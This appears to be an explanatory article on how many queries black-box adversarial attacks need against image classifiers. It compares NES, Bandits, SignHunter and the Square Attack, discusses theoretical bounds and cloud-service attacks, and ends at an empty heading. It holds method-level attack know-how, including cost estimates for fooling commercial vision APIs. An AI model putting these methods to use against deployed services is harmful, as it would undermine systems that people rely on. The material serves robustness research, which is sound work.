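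$$\frac{2}{e_0}\sqrt{d\,\ln\frac{2}{1-e_1}}$$

values. For an input the size of Inception v3's, going from 5% to 99% error takes at most about 47,700 changes, or 18% of the values. For CIFAR-10 the formula gives more changes than there are values.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) improved this in *Computational Concentration of Measure* by using the factor by which a value changes the chance, instead of the difference. If the attacker knew the chances exactly, the expected number of changes would be at most $\sqrt{2d\ln(1/e_0)}$, which is about 1,270 in the same example. With estimated chances, the bound is the same up to a constant factor, and they show that no attack can do better than that. Their attack also works when the ordinary error is as small as one over any fixed power of $d$.

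The number of queries is polynomial but still very large. In the Inception-sized example, the threshold in Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack is about 0.00003. Estimating a 5% probability to that precision takes about 50 million queries, and the attacker needs at least one such estimate for each input value, so the total is more than ten trillion queries per input.

For the l2 norm, Etesami and colleagues' polynomial-query attack doesn't reach the best possible radius. On the unit sphere, it finds errors within a distance of order $d^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, while errors exist within about $d^{-1/2}$. Even so, the result limits what a high query complexity in Głuch and Urbanke's sense guarantees. Głuch and Urbanke write that a defense with a query complexity exponential in d would arguably solve the robustness problem. They suggest that nearest neighbours on the two spheres might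 need exponentially many training points, and an attacker exponentially many queries. But if that classifier's error rate isn't negligible, the attack on the sphere finds adversarial examples for it one input at a time with polynomially many queries.

Images don't meet the assumptions, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Etesami and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent values, but in that version each change affects how the later values are drawn, so the result can be far from the original image. They say their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* left open whether the distribution of natural images is concentrated at all.

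Etesami and colleagues show how much scores help an attacker by proving that no polynomial number of label queries is enough if every query must stay inside the allowed ball. Until such an attacker succeeds, every reply is the same ("still classified correctly"), so it could choose all its queries in advance and do just as well. Queries chosen in advance fail when each value $x_i$ is +1 or −1 and the classifier errs if $\sum_i a_i x_i \le 0$, where the attacker doesn't know the signs $a_i$. An attacker who knew the signs would have to flip only about √d values, but one who guesses has to flip a number of order d to move the sum as far. The polynomial attack avoids this limit by querying random completions, most of which are far outside the ball.

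A score-based attacker who sees the sum itself can stay inside the ball. Because the sum is linear, flipping one value at a time reveals every sign after d + 1 queries.

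## How many queries do attacks use in practice?

Attacks on ImageNet classifiers needed hundreds of thousands of queries in 2017. Successful untargeted attacks on Inception v3 averaged fewer than 2,000 queries in 2018 and about 200 by 2020, both with an l-infinity radius of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

### ZOO, NES and Bandits

Chen, Zhang and colleagues' ZOO (2017) uses central differences to estimate the gradient for a few pixel values at a time, and updates those values without computing the full gradient. It looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, which takes more queries than finding any successful perturbation within a fixed radius. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry estimate that ZOO needs hundreds of thousands of queries to attack an ImageNet classifier.

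NES estimates the gradient by averaging differences along random directions, then uses that estimate in PGD. In Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry's l-infinity tests, it made 100 queries per step, so its average of 1,735 queries amounts to about 17 steps.

Their own attack, Bandits, uses only two queries per step. It keeps an estimate of the gradient from one step to the next. At each step, it shifts the estimate slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then queries the model on two copies of the image, one moved along each shifted estimate. It adjusts the estimate towards whichever version lowered the margin more, and moves the image along the adjusted estimate. The full version also uses a single gradient value per colour channel for each 6-by-6 tile of pixels, which reduces the unknowns on Inception v3 from 268,203 to about 7,500.

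The table gives their results on Inception v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries. The "shared" columns average over the images that NES solved.

| Attack | l-infinity: mean | Failed | Shared | l2: mean | Failed | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, running guess only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandits, with tiles as well | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 |

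Under l-infinity, the running guess alone halves the failure rate but slightly raises the mean query count, because the mean now includes harder images. On the images that NES solved, it uses 30% fewer queries. According to the paper's text, the full attack is five times as query-efficient as NES on the shared images under l2, but the figures in its table give a factor of only 2.9.

Bandits also did better than NES on ResNet-50 and VGG16, except that under l2 on VGG16 it failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES.

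### SignHunter and the Square Attack

SignHunter (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020) searches directly for the sign of each slope. It assigns a sign to every pixel value and moves each value by ε in that direction. It then flips the signs in one block of the image at a time, starting with a large block and moving to smaller ones, and keeps every flip that raises the classification loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's output is.

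The Square Attack starts by raising or lowering the colour values of one-pixel-wide vertical stripes by ε at random. It then recolours random squares and keeps the changes that help.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared both with several other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 10,000 queries. Moon and colleagues' Parsimonious attack also changes every value by ±ε, block by block on a grid that it gradually refines. DFO, by Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), uses evolutionary algorithms to choose a value for each tile of a fixed grid. It has a continuous version (DFO-c) and a discrete one (DFO-d). SimBA-DCT adds or subtracts one wave pattern at a time. Each cell below gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries. A dash means no result was available.

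| Norm and radius | Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.05 | Bandits | 3.4% / 957 / 218 | 1.4% / 727 / 136 | 2.0% / 394 / 36 |
| | Parsimonious | 1.5% / 722 / 237 | – | – |
| | DFO-c | 0.8% / 630 / 259 | 0.0% / 270 / 143 | 0.1% / 219 / 107 |
| | DFO-d | 2.3% / 424 / 20 | 1.2% / 417 / 20 | 0.5% / 211 / 2 |
| | SignHunter | 1.0% / 471 / 95 | 0.1% / 129 / 39 | 0.3% / 95 / 43 |
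| | Square Attack | 0.3% / 197 / 24 | 0.0% / 73 / 11 | 0.0% / 31 / 1 |
| l2, 5 | Bandits | 9.8% / 1,486 / 660 | 6.8% / 939 / 392 | 10.2% / 511 / 196 |
| | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% / 651 / 564 | 12.7% / 582 / 467 | 7.9% / 452 / 360 |
| | Square Attack | 7.1% / 1,100 / 385 | 0.7% / 616 / 170 | 0.8% / 377 / 109 |

Under l-infinity, the Square Attack has the lowest mean query count and failure rate on all three networks. Its median of 1 query on VGG-16-BN means that the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. On ResNet-50, starting from random ±ε noise instead of stripes raised the median from 11 to 26. Over 1,000 images, the random seed has little effect on the mean, which averaged 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2 across ten runs on ResNet-50.

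For Bandits on Inception v3 under l-infinity, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry report 1,117 queries and a 4.6% failure rate, while Andriushchenko and colleagues report 957 queries and 3.4%. The later paper attributes the difference to a bug in the Bandits code. The networks expect standardized pixel values, but the code skipped standardization when selecting the images that a network classified correctly, so it attacked the wrong set of images. Fixing the bug made the most difference on VGG-16-BN, where the failure rate fell from 8.4% to 2.0%.

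The mean number of queries on Inception v3 fell by a factor of nine from NES to the Square Attack. This understates the progress, because NES failed on more than a fifth of the images. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, NES averages about 3,570 and the Square Attack about 226, a factor of 16. That factor is approximate, because the bug may have affected the NES figures too.

### Targeted attacks, smaller radii and l2

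Targeted attacks take many more queries than untargeted ones. On Inception v3 at the same l-infinity radius, with random target classes and a budget of 100,000 queries, the Square Attack succeeded on every image but averaged 4,584 queries, 23 times its untargeted mean. Its median rose from 24 to 2,859. The better version of DFO averaged 6,662 queries, Parsimonious 7,184, SignHunter 8,814 and Bandits 25,341, and Bandits failed on 7.5% of images. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark also allowed targeted attacks 100,000 queries, because most would not have produced a single adversarial example with 10,000.

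Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the margin loss works poorly for targeted attacks. They suspect that the strongest competing class keeps changing during the attack, so successive changes to the image partly cancel. They instead minimized the cross-entropy of the target class, which depends on all the class scores. Targeted attacks remained hard under l2. With a radius of 5 and a limit of 60,000 queries, the Square Attack failed on 33.5% of 200 images, SimBA-DCT on 25.5% and Bandits on 24.5%.

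A radius of 0.05 produces visible changes, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran the untargeted Square Attack at 4/255 (about 0.016), where people can't see the perturbation. The table gives mean queries, with failure rates in brackets.

| Norm and radius | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.05 | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 1,013 (5.4%) | 652 (0.3%) | 424 (0.5%) |
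| l2, 5 | 1,100 (7.1%) | 616 (0.7%) | 377 (0.8%) |

The smaller l-infinity radius raised the mean number of queries by factors of 5, 9 and 14. In the linear model, this number grows with the inverse square of the radius, which predicts a factor of about 10. The agreement is rough, and the factor for Inception v3 would be larger if the mean included the failures.

The last two rows are surprisingly similar. An l2 change of 5, spread evenly over the image, is about 0.01 per pixel value, close to 4/255. The smaller allowed change, much more than the norm itself, is probably why the l2 attack needs more queries than the standard l-infinity attack.

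### Newer networks and newer comparisons

Most of these counts come from convolutional networks designed before 2017. Zheng and colleagues ran 16 score-based attacks on newer networks too, with an l-infinity radius of 0.03 and a budget of 10,000 queries. They divided the mean number of queries by the success rate, so a higher value means a harder target. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt were harder targets than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for most attacks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates every patch to every other, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with a more modern design. Inception v3 was sometimes just as hard, for example for Bandits and Parsimonious.

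Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, ran six score-based attacks against eleven networks under the same protocol. The attacks work inside a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in a series of denoising steps. The model first converts the original image into a partly noisy, compressed version called a latent. As the model reconstructs the image over five steps, the attack repeatedly alters this latent instead of changing pixels directly, using the target network's scores to choose each change.

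The protocol limits each change to the latent but sets no radius for the pixels, so the query counts aren't comparable with those above. The table shows accuracy after each attack, averaged over the eleven networks. Without an attack, it was 89.4%.

| Attack on the latent | Up to 360 queries | Up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD (one-sided differences, sign steps) | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
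| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

The ranking differs greatly from the one for pixels. NES, the weakest attack in the 2018 comparison, beats both Bandits and the Square Attack. Chen, Cheng and colleagues observe that the best attacks change the whole latent with every query, while the Square Attack changes one region at a time and SimBA a single coordinate. The Square Attack's lead therefore seems to depend on working with pixels.

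The diffusion model can also help the attack by steering the reconstruction towards the class with the second-highest score. This takes one extra query per step and lowered the average accuracy under ZO-signSGD from 12.1% to 6.1%, but made the images less natural by a standard measure of image quality.

The four vision transformers in this comparison were again harder to attack than the older convolutional networks. With up to 720 queries, NES reduced their accuracy to between 13.5% and 21.6%, compared with 5.2% to 11.5% for ResNet-50, VGG-19, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3. But ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, kept 23.1%, more than any transformer, so the transformer design can't be the whole explanation.

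### Adversarially trained networks

Chen, Cheng and colleagues attacked four networks from the Inception family that had been trained on adversarial examples to resist them (adversarial training). ZO-signSGD reduced their average accuracy to 15.5% with up to 360 queries and to 9.6% with up to 720, which is lower than for the ordinary networks. These results are little evidence about strong defenses, because the training had covered changes to pixels, while the attack made changes through a diffusion model, and these networks are far from the most robust available. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) complain that researchers mostly test new black-box attacks against weak defenses. They argue that the conclusions don't hold for more robust models.

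On a network that does resist the attack, the mean number of queries can be very misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the Square Attack on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network:

| Norm and radius | Robust accuracy | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 87.0% | 299 | 52 |
| l2, 2 | 16.0% | 1,454 | 742 |

The l-infinity attack failed on most images, and its mean of 299 queries covers only the few it solved. The low mean therefore doesn't show that the network is weaker under l-infinity, the norm it was trained for. A stricter test ran the l-infinity attack with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image, and the network still classified 88.25% of the full test set correctly. The 87.0% figure comes from a smaller sample.

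### Attacks on cloud services

Nearly all these experiments ran on the researchers' own computers, with direct access to the network's input. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022; workshop version 2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, argue that such tests make attacks look more efficient than they would be against a cloud service. They give three reasons:

- **Encoding.** Clients usually send images to a service as JPEG files, and JPEG compression can remove part of the perturbation. Local tests pass the exact pixel values to the network.
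- **Resizing.** A service shrinks a large image to the network's input size. Most published attacks perturb the image after this step, so they assume that the attacker knows the input size, and they have fewer pixel values to search over.
- **Invalid pixel values.** The Bandits code doesn't keep pixel values within the valid range. A local network accepts such an image, but an image service wouldn't.

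To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues ran SimBA, the Square Attack and Bandits on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an l-infinity radius of 0.05 and a budget of 1,000 queries. They attacked each model locally and through a cloud interface. The Square Attack and Bandits had clearly lower success rates through the interface, and the Square Attack also needed more queries. Resizing especially hurt Bandits. When a service shrinks an image, it may ignore many of the original pixels, and changing an ignored pixel has no effect on the scores. SimBA did about equally well in both settings, but succeeded on only about 5% of images.

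The interface appears to have been DeepAPI, a service that Wu and colleagues built around standard networks such as ResNet-50. The experiment therefore shows how encoding and resizing affect an attack, but it doesn't measure how well any commercial service resists one. The published query counts can still be right as measurements of a network's robustness, but they are too low as estimates of how many queries an attack on a service would take.

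Wu and colleagues give a typical response time of 0.5 to 2 seconds per remote query, so 1,000 queries take between 8 and 33 minutes. A local graphics processor handles more than 100 queries per second. An attacker can work on many images in parallel, but the Square Attack's queries for a single image must run in sequence because each depends on the previous reply. At Google Cloud Vision's price of about $1 per thousand requests, Wu and colleagues' experiment would have cost about $1,000 per attack.

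Attacks on commercial services have nevertheless succeeded. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues ran a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision in 2018. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports fooling the same service on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries, at an l-infinity radius of 12 on the 0–255 scale. This attack used 20 substitute models, and any change in the top label counted as a success. Such a change is fairly easy to cause because the service chooses from a very broad set of labels and usually returns about ten per image.

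With so few queries, these attacks must have done most of their optimization on the substitutes. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) tested attacks of this type in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that refining the perturbations with queries brought little or no benefit over using the substitutes alone.

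## Why do attacks on images need far fewer queries than the worst-case bounds?

The ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 takes 150,528 input values, so measuring one full gradient requires 150,529 queries. The Square Attack fools this network after 73 queries on average at the usual l-infinity radius of 0.05. In the linear model, an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient needs about d(r/ε)² queries, where d is the number of input values, r is the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier, and ε is the allowed radius. This is far below d when r is much smaller than ε, and an attacker who can partly predict the gradient needs even fewer queries. Ordinary image classifiers have both a small r and partly predictable gradients, but the small r seems to account for most of the gap.

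### A rough direction is enough

The optimization bounds count the queries needed to get near the minimum of the loss. An attack on an undefended network succeeds long before that, when the margin drops below zero and the image is misclassified, so the attacker can follow a poor estimate of the gradient.

In the one-step test by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, setting 20% of the signs correctly and the rest at random fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images at a radius of 0.05. About half of the random signs are also right, so roughly 60% of all signs agreed with the gradient. But the right and wrong random signs largely cancel, so to first order the step lowers the loss only as much as an exact sign step of size 0.01. Most images in the test therefore seem to need no more than about a fifth of the allowed radius. The true share of images fooled by the step may be somewhat lower than 60%,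 because the test counts every misclassified image, possibly including some that the network got wrong before the step.

In a second version of the test, the pixel values with the steepest slopes get the correct signs. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) repeated this version on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on all three, correct signs for the top 30% were enough for a misclassification rate of about 70%. The 30% figure makes the attacker's task look easier than it is. If the slopes follow a bell curve, the steepest 30% make up 58% of the sum of all absolute slopes, so the step is already more than half as effective as a perfect one. An attacker also doesn't know in advance which slopes are the steepest.

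Recovering the whole sign vector with certainty would take at least d/log₂(d + 1) queries, even if each reply gave the attacker the exact number of wrong signs in its guess. This bound, which Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly cite, comes to about 14,900 queries on Inception v3. Attacks that succeed after a few hundred queries must therefore be using far less information than full recovery requires.

### How much of the radius does an image need?

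In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) ran Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which looks for small perturbations, on ImageNet images with 150,528 values each. The attack succeeded on every image, with a mean squared change of 0.0000278 per value. This corresponds to an l2 length of about 2.05, or 41% of the usual l2 radius of 5. This length is an upper estimate of r, because the attack doesn't always find the smallest change.

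Because the formula d(r/ε)² depends on the square of r, the mean squared change gives the mean number of queries. This mean is about 25,000 queries for an l2 radius of 5, and about 2,600 for an l-infinity radius of 0.05 if the slopes are normally distributed. The l-infinity ball allows a much longer total change, so attacking an image takes a smaller fraction of it.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports the accuracy of several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. The paper doesn't give the ratio r/ε for each image, but the accuracies put limits on it.

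| Training | l-infinity radius | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4/255 | 0.2% |
| Normal | 8/255 | 0.0% |
| Normal, then fine-tuned on adversarial examples | 4/255 | 56.9% |
| Adversarial from the start | 8/255 | 43.7% |

On the normal network, nearly every image has an adversarial example within less than half of the larger radius. On the fine-tuned network, PGD found no adversarial example within 4/255 for more than half of the test images. If PGD didn't miss any, r/ε is above 1 for these images and no number of queries would be enough to find one.

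### Successive gradients

An attacker could also start from a good guess about the gradient, such as the gradient from the previous step. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry ran NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, computed the true gradient at every step, and found that the cosine similarity between consecutive gradients was typically about 0.9. An attacker who estimated a gradient to that accuracy from scratch would need about 0.81d directions, or 217,000 on Inception v3.

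The attacker has only an estimate of the previous gradient, though, so the correlation doesn't supply new information. It does keep old measurements useful for longer, but it is unclear how much longer. An average NES run on Inception v3 takes about 17 steps. If the changes from step to step were unrelated, a cosine similarity of 0.9 between successive gradients would fall to 0.17 over the run.

The gradients stayed correlated even with l2 steps of length 4, close to the whole allowed perturbation. This seems to give only limited support to the linear model, in which the gradient never changes. An NES step is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the test mostly measured how the gradient changes under nearly random movement. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the loss curves most along a few directions, and that the gradient partly lines up with the most curved one. The gradient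 may therefore change faster when an attack makes more progress along it.

Carrying the gradient estimate forward reduces queries modestly in practice. On the images that NES solved, the version of Bandits that uses only this technique needed 30% fewer queries than NES under l-infinity and 18% fewer under l2.

### Neighbouring pixels and low frequencies

The gradient is also partly predictable in space, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry divided the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images into square tiles and replaced every slope with the average over its tile. The cosine similarity between the result and the original gradient stayed fairly high even for large tiles.

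A small extension of the cosine rule says when this helps. Suppose the attacker searches only in a subspace of d′ dimensions, and that this subspace contains a share s of the gradient's squared length. With k directions inside the subspace, where k is at most d′,

$$\cos^2(\hat g, g) \approx \frac{s\,k}{d'}$$

An unrestricted search gives k/d, so the restriction saves a factor of s·d/d′. Bandits uses tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, which makes d′ about 36 times smaller than d. If the slopes of neighbouring pixels were unrelated, the tiles would keep 1/36 of the gradient's squared length and the factor would be 1, so reducing the dimension would save no queries. The attacker gains only if the remaining directions hold more than a proportional share of the squared length, which for these tiles means a cosine above 1/6 between the tiled gradient and the original.

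Guo and colleagues chose a different subspace. They described each colour channel as a sum of cosine waves, as JPEG does, and kept only the low-frequency waves. They reasoned that most of a photograph's content is in the low frequencies, so a network trained on photographs should respond to them.

They first added random noise of a fixed l2 length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often ResNet-50 misclassified them. Low-frequency noise caused many more errors than ordinary pixel noise of the same length. It caused the most errors when limited to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, or 1/64 of all dimensions.

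They then restricted the Carlini–Wagner attack to the same kind of subspace:

| Frequencies kept in each direction | Dimensions | Success rate | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 0.000028 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.000069 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

When restricted to 2,352 dimensions, the attack still succeeded on every image, and the squared change was only 2.5 times as large as without the restriction. In the linear model, restricting the attack to a subspace multiplies the smallest squared change by 1/s, so s is about 0.4. The saving s·d/d′ would be a factor of about 26.

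The measured savings are much smaller. Low-frequency search made NES about twice as fast and reduced the queries of a label-only attack by a factor of about four. Tiles helped Bandits about as much, cutting its queries by factors of 1.7 under l-infinity and 2.4 under l2 on the images that NES solved. The savings may be smaller because the white-box attack follows a changing gradient over many steps, so it can find a good low-frequency perturbation even if the low-frequency part of the gradient at the original image is much smaller than 40%.

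Guo and colleagues also cite Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), who found that restricting an attack to high frequencies doesn't bring the same benefit. That fits the formula, since a high-frequency subspace can be just as small but presumably contains less of the gradient.

### Why squares?

The Square Attack builds similar knowledge into the changes it tries. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter by removing them in turn and attacking ResNet-50 on 1,000 images. The "scattered" versions change as many pixels as the square would contain, but at random positions across the image.

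| Pixels changed together | Signs | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Independent | Random noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
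| Square | One per colour channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

No version failed on any image within 10,000 queries, so the means cover the same images and can be compared directly.

The second row is the most informative about the gap between theory and practice, because this version uses no knowledge of how images or networks are built. It still needs only 393 queries, about 380 times fewer than estimating one full gradient would take. The design's refinements together reduce the number of queries by a further factor of 5.4. In the linear model, 393 queries would be enough if the typical image needed only about 5% of the allowed radius. That is less than the Carlini–Wagner perturbations suggest, but those were an upper estimate. The 5% figure is also rough, because random search gains less information from each query than the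 linear model assumes.

Giving all the changed pixels in a colour channel the same sign reduces the mean number of queries by more than half when the pixels form a square, but by only 15% when they are scattered. This difference would arise if neighbouring slopes tend to have the same sign. If every slope in one channel of a square of side h equals a, changing all the values by 2ε with one sign changes the loss by 2εah². With independent signs, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is about 1.6εah. For h = 50, a shared sign therefore changes the loss about 60 times as much. Real gradients are much less regular, and the measured saving in queries is a factor of 2.1. Using a single sign for all three colour channels was no better than using independent signs, so the similarity between neighbours doesn't seem to extend across colours.

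Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for squares, based on the first layer of a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Each output is a weighted sum of the pixel values in one window of, say, 3 by 3 pixels. If the attacker changes every value in the window by up to ε, the output can change by as much as ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If some of the values stay the same, the largest possible change is smaller.

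An attacker who can change a fixed number of pixels should therefore arrange them to cover as many complete windows as possible. With 36 pixels and a 3-by-3 filter, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 4-by-9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2-by-18 strip contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the shape closest to one, always covers the most windows. In the experiment, the attack took 73 queries with squares and 93 with rectangles of random proportions but the same average area.

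The argument covers only the largest possible change in the first layer, and other layers lie between that one and the class scores. Reaching that maximum requires the sign of each change to match the sign of the corresponding filter weight, but the attack uses one sign for the whole square. If an edge-detecting filter's weights add up to zero in each colour channel, a uniform change to the square affects the filter's output only in windows that cross the square's border.

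Low frequency can't be the only useful property of a perturbation, because vertical stripes one pixel wide were a better starting pattern than random noise. These stripes vary as fast as possible from left to right, although they are constant from top to bottom. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them. Horizontal stripes were slightly worse than vertical ones, with a mean of 83 queries.

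### Replacing d with an effective dimension

The convergence guarantees contain the factor d because they allow the loss to curve equally strongly in every direction. If it curves strongly in only a few directions, a smaller number can replace d. Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*.

Their starting point is the Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the loss curves along d perpendicular directions, and the largest absolute value is at most the smoothness constant β. The effective dimension is

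$$\mathrm{ED}_\alpha = \sup_x \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i(x)^\alpha$$

where σᵢ(x) is the i-th largest absolute eigenvalue at the image x. The choice of α depends on the method. For the plain random-direction method α is 1, and ED₁ is the sum of the absolute curvatures at the image where this sum is largest. It can't exceed βd. Dividing it by β gives a pure number that is comparable with d.

To see where it enters, suppose that a single matrix A, with no negative eigenvalues and a largest eigenvalue of β, bounds the curvature everywhere. Take one step along a random Gaussian direction u, as in the derivation of the factor d. The curvature penalty is now proportional to

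$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot g)^2\; u^\top A u\big] = \mathrm{tr}(A)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 + 2\,g^\top A g$$

where tr(A) is the sum of A's eigenvalues. The old bound was β(d + 2)‖g‖². The new one is at most (tr(A) + 2β)‖g‖², so tr(A)/β replaces d. The attacker can take longer steps because a random direction mostly points where the loss is nearly flat.

Suppose the i-th eigenvalue of A is β/i^q, so a larger q means faster decay. The table shows the result for Inception v3's input size. The last column gives the number of evaluations that guarantees reaching a gradient length of τ = 0.1, assuming two evaluations per step and β = Δ = 1.

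| Decay exponent q | tr(A)/β | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal curvature everywhere) | 268,203 | 107 million |
| 1/2 | 1,034 | 415,000 |
| 1 | 13.1 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1,500 |

If q is above 1, the sum stays bounded however large the image is. If q is 1, it grows only as the logarithm of d, and if q is 1/2, it grows as the square root of d.

Yue and colleagues prove their dimension-free bounds for convex quadratic functions, and say that the analysis extends to losses whose curvature has a uniform upper bound like A. Their theorem for general non-convex losses is weaker. It assumes that the Hessian changes at a bounded rate. Without constants and logarithmic factors, it requires

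$$\mathrm{ED}_{1/2}\,\tau^{-7/4} + d\,\tau^{-3/2}$$

queries, compared with dτ^(−7/4) for the best earlier method. The second term still contains d. At τ = 0.1, it alone comes to about 8.5 million for Inception v3's input size, and the new bound can be at most 1.8 times smaller than the old one, however fast the spectrum decays.

It is also uncertain whether image classifiers have such a spectrum. Yue and colleagues plot two examples with fast decay, one for a least-squares model on MNIST and one for the weights of a small neural network. Neither example shows the curvature that an attacker faces, which is with respect to the classifier's input.

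Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the relevant curvature by computing all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian for a ResNet-18 at 100 random CIFAR-10 test images. They did the same for a dataset of photographed house numbers. On average, only a few eigenvalues were large. At 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average cosine between the gradient and the most strongly curved direction was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction.

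These measurements depend on the chosen scale. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear functions of the image, so their exact Hessian is zero wherever it exists, which would give the margin loss on logits an effective dimension of zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much the gradient changes over a small but finite distance. Their averages make a fast-decaying spectrum plausible for the typical image, but the theorem requires a bound that holds everywhere.

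A more basic problem with using effective dimension to explain attacks is that the theory lets the image move any distance. If the loss is exactly linear, its curvature is zero, so tr(A) is zero and nothing limits the step size. Yet an attacker confined to an l2 ball still needs about d(r/ε)² queries, because sideways movement uses up the allowed radius without raising the loss. A small effective dimension can therefore explain why curvature doesn't slow attacks down much, but not why they find a good enough direction inside the ball.

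### Are gradients sparse?

If only a few pixel values had large slopes, compressed sensing methods could find them with few queries. These methods recover a vector with s large entries from far fewer than d measurements.

Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)*, build an optimizer on this assumption. It measures slopes along about s log(d/s) random ±1 directions, then searches for the vector with at most s nonzero entries that best fits the results. The method also works when the gradient is only approximately sparse, as long as its entries, sorted by size, fall off fast enough, which they call compressibility. Their bound for non-convex losses is of order s log(d)/τ² queries, which grows only logarithmically with d. The bound holds down to an accuracy that depends on the noise in the function values.

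Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry looked for sparsity in the gradients and didn't find it. They computed the gradients of Inception v3 on 5,000 ImageNet images and measured how much of the squared length the largest entries held, using pixel values, wavelets (small localized wave patterns) and a basis fitted to the data by principal component analysis. None of the three made the gradients significantly sparse, though they concede that another basis might. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly likewise report that the slopes have similar magnitudes. This helps their own attack, because when it flips the signs in a block, the change in the loss works like a vote among the pixel values, which is most informative when they all have similar weight.

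Cai and colleagues also examined gradients at 100 random points in an adversarial attack on ImageNet, and judged them compressible from how the sorted entries decayed. But they computed each gradient only within a random 1,000-dimensional subspace, less than 1% of the input's dimensions. If 100 pixel values out of 268,203 held most of the gradient, a random sample of 1,000 values would usually contain none of them.

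Any list of numbers decreases once it is sorted, so compressibility depends on how fast the slopes decrease. Under Cai and colleagues' definition, the 1,000th largest slope has to be less than a thousandth of the gradient's length. If the slopes on Inception v3 followed a bell curve, the 1,000th would be about 0.0056 of the length, more than five times too large, and the 10,000th would be about 40 times too large. The measurements on 5,000 full gradients are stronger evidence, and they count against compressibility in the bases that attackers normally use.

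Sparse attacks can succeed without a sparse gradient, so their success doesn't show that gradients are sparse. *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (2021) proposes an attack that looks for a sparse perturbation among an image's wavelet coefficients. This is compatible with Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry seeing no sparsity in the wavelets they tried. If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 1% hold about 8% of its squared length. A perturbation limited to those entries has a cosine of 0.29 with the gradient, which is enough for an image that a perturbation along the full gradient would get misclassified within 29% of the allowed l2 radius.

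Sparsity isn't needed to explain the low query counts either. One ZORO gradient estimate on Inception v3 would take about 5,600 queries with s = 1,000 and about 790 with s = 100. The Square Attack, which doesn't assume sparsity, needs 197 queries for the entire attack.

### What changes on robust networks

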